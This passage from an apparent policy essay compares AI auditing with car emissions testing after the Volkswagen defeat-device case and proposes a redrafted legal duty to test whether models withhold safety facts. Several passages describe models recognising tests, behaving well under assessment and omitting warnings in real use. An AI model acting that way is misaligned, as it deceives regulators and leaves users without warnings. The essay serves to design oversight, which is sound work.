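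A law that had rejected probes in June would have needed review within months, while one that had adopted the earlier probe in 2025 would have relied on its published detection rate for more than a year before anyone corrected that rate. The new result should be treated with the same caution until other teams reproduce it, particularly because Hollinsworth and colleagues acknowledge that their training data is largely artificial. Even if the figures are accurate, only about 3% of the statements the probe flags would be lies where one statement in 1,000 is a lie.

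The weakness of a review clause is that somebody has to decide whether the event that triggers the review has occurred. Companies can dispute whether two teams were independent or whether their test cases were realistic. If they also control access to the models, they can delay the research that would trigger a review, though a yearly review limits the delay.

### The precedent of car emissions

Regulators have dealt before with a product that behaved differently when tested. In 2015, American officials accused Volkswagen of fitting diesel cars with software that detected laboratory tests. The software ran the emission controls fully during a test but reduced them on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

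The European Union already banned such "defeat devices", but its approval procedure relied on laboratory tests. It had been preparing a road test before the scandal and adopted rules for one in 2016. A car now carries portable measuring equipment through towns and along country roads and motorways. Manufacturers must also tell the approval authority about their emission strategies, including when and why the software changes how the controls work. On the road, new types of car could at first emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides. Officials accepted a less exact measurement because it was closer to ordinary use, and they stated the allowance openly.

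Both measures have counterparts for AI models. An inspector can examine a random sample of real conversations, with names removed, as well as answers to test questions. A developer can disclose every instruction, filter or training objective that it expects to change the model's behaviour in particular circumstances, including when the model detects a test.

The comparison with emissions testing fails because no instrument measures withheld knowledge, even in real conversations. A sensor in an exhaust pipe measures the harmful substance directly, so inspectors don't need to know what the engine's software represents.

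Volkswagen's engineers knew that their software detected emissions tests, so a law could have required them to disclose it. A language model may learn to recognise tests during training without anyone intending it, and a developer cannot disclose a strategy it doesn't know about. A car also produces exhaust whenever its engine runs, so one drive reveals a good deal about its emissions, but serious requests for help with a weapon are so rare that a sample of ordinary conversations may contain none. Road testing is therefore a better template for duties about everyday behaviour, such as giving safety warnings, than for duties about catastrophic abilities.

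### Redrafting a duty not to withhold knowledge

An inspector could not apply the following clause, which a legislature might plausibly write: "The provider shall ensure that the model does not withhold safety-relevant knowledge." "Knowledge" might mean everything in the weights or only what the model can recall. "Withhold" suggests that the model could have given the information but did not, and showing this requires evidence about its internal state. The clause doesn't specify which information is relevant to safety, and "ensure" allows no errors.

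The following version combines a bounded claim with disclosure, access and review. Its figures are illustrative.

1. The authority shall keep a list of at least 5,000 safety facts. For each fact, it shall write a direct question and several ordinary requests to which a competent adviser would reply by mentioning the fact. It shall keep the questions and requests secret until it has used them.
2. Before release, and after any material change to the weights, standing instructions, filters or searchable documents, an assessor shall draw 500 facts at random. For each fact, the assessor shall send the direct question and one ordinary request, in separate conversations and under the settings that users have.
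3. The model passes if it states at least 450 of the facts in reply to the direct questions, and mentions at least 97% of those same facts in reply to the ordinary requests. It must also give irrelevant warnings in no more than 10 of 200 conversations in which no warning is needed.
4. The provider shall disclose any instruction, filter or training objective that it expects to make the model omit a safety fact.
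5. Every three months, the assessor shall examine 1,000 real conversations, chosen at random and with names removed. Where a listed fact is missing, the assessor shall put the direct question to the model and publish how often it then gives the fact.
6. If the provider refuses access or fails to produce records that this clause requires, the authority shall treat the model as having failed.
7. The authority shall review the list and the limits every year.

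One of the facts could be the interaction between simvastatin and clarithromycin that injured the patient in the liability example. The direct question is whether the two drugs interact. In the ordinary request, a patient mentions that she takes simvastatin and asks what she should know about clarithromycin.

Suppose a model states 480 of the 500 facts when the assessor asks directly, but mentions only 449 of those 480 in reply to the ordinary requests. It has left out 31, or 6.5%, so it fails. Under the clause, it fails even if the developer can show that it did not hide the facts but failed to recall them in that context, because the patient needs the warning in either case.

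The 97% limit allows for some chance variation. A model that omits 5% of the facts it can state would pass that part of the test about 2% of the time, while one that omits 2% would pass more than 90% of the time. The limit on irrelevant warnings stops a developer from passing by attaching every warning to every answer.

The redraft loses an important distinction between a model that conceals a fact and one that fails to recall it. The first may be more dangerous in other situations. An authority that wanted to tell them apart would have to investigate separately, using the disclosures and any available internal tests.

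The redraft also covers only facts the authority already knows. If a model had worked out from its training data that a common medicine damages the heart, before any doctor noticed, the original clause would require it to tell people, but the redraft would not, because the fact would not be on the list. Some legislators may have wanted the duty mainly to cover such discoveries.

Some users will still go without a warning, because a model can pass while omitting up to 3% of the facts it can state. If a million patients a year each needed one such warning, up to 30,000 might not get it.

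Finally, a model that recognised the assessor's questions could give every warning during the test and omit them later. The check on real conversations would probably reveal this if the omissions were common, but if the model omitted one warning in 10,000, a sample of 1,000 conversations would most likely contain no example.
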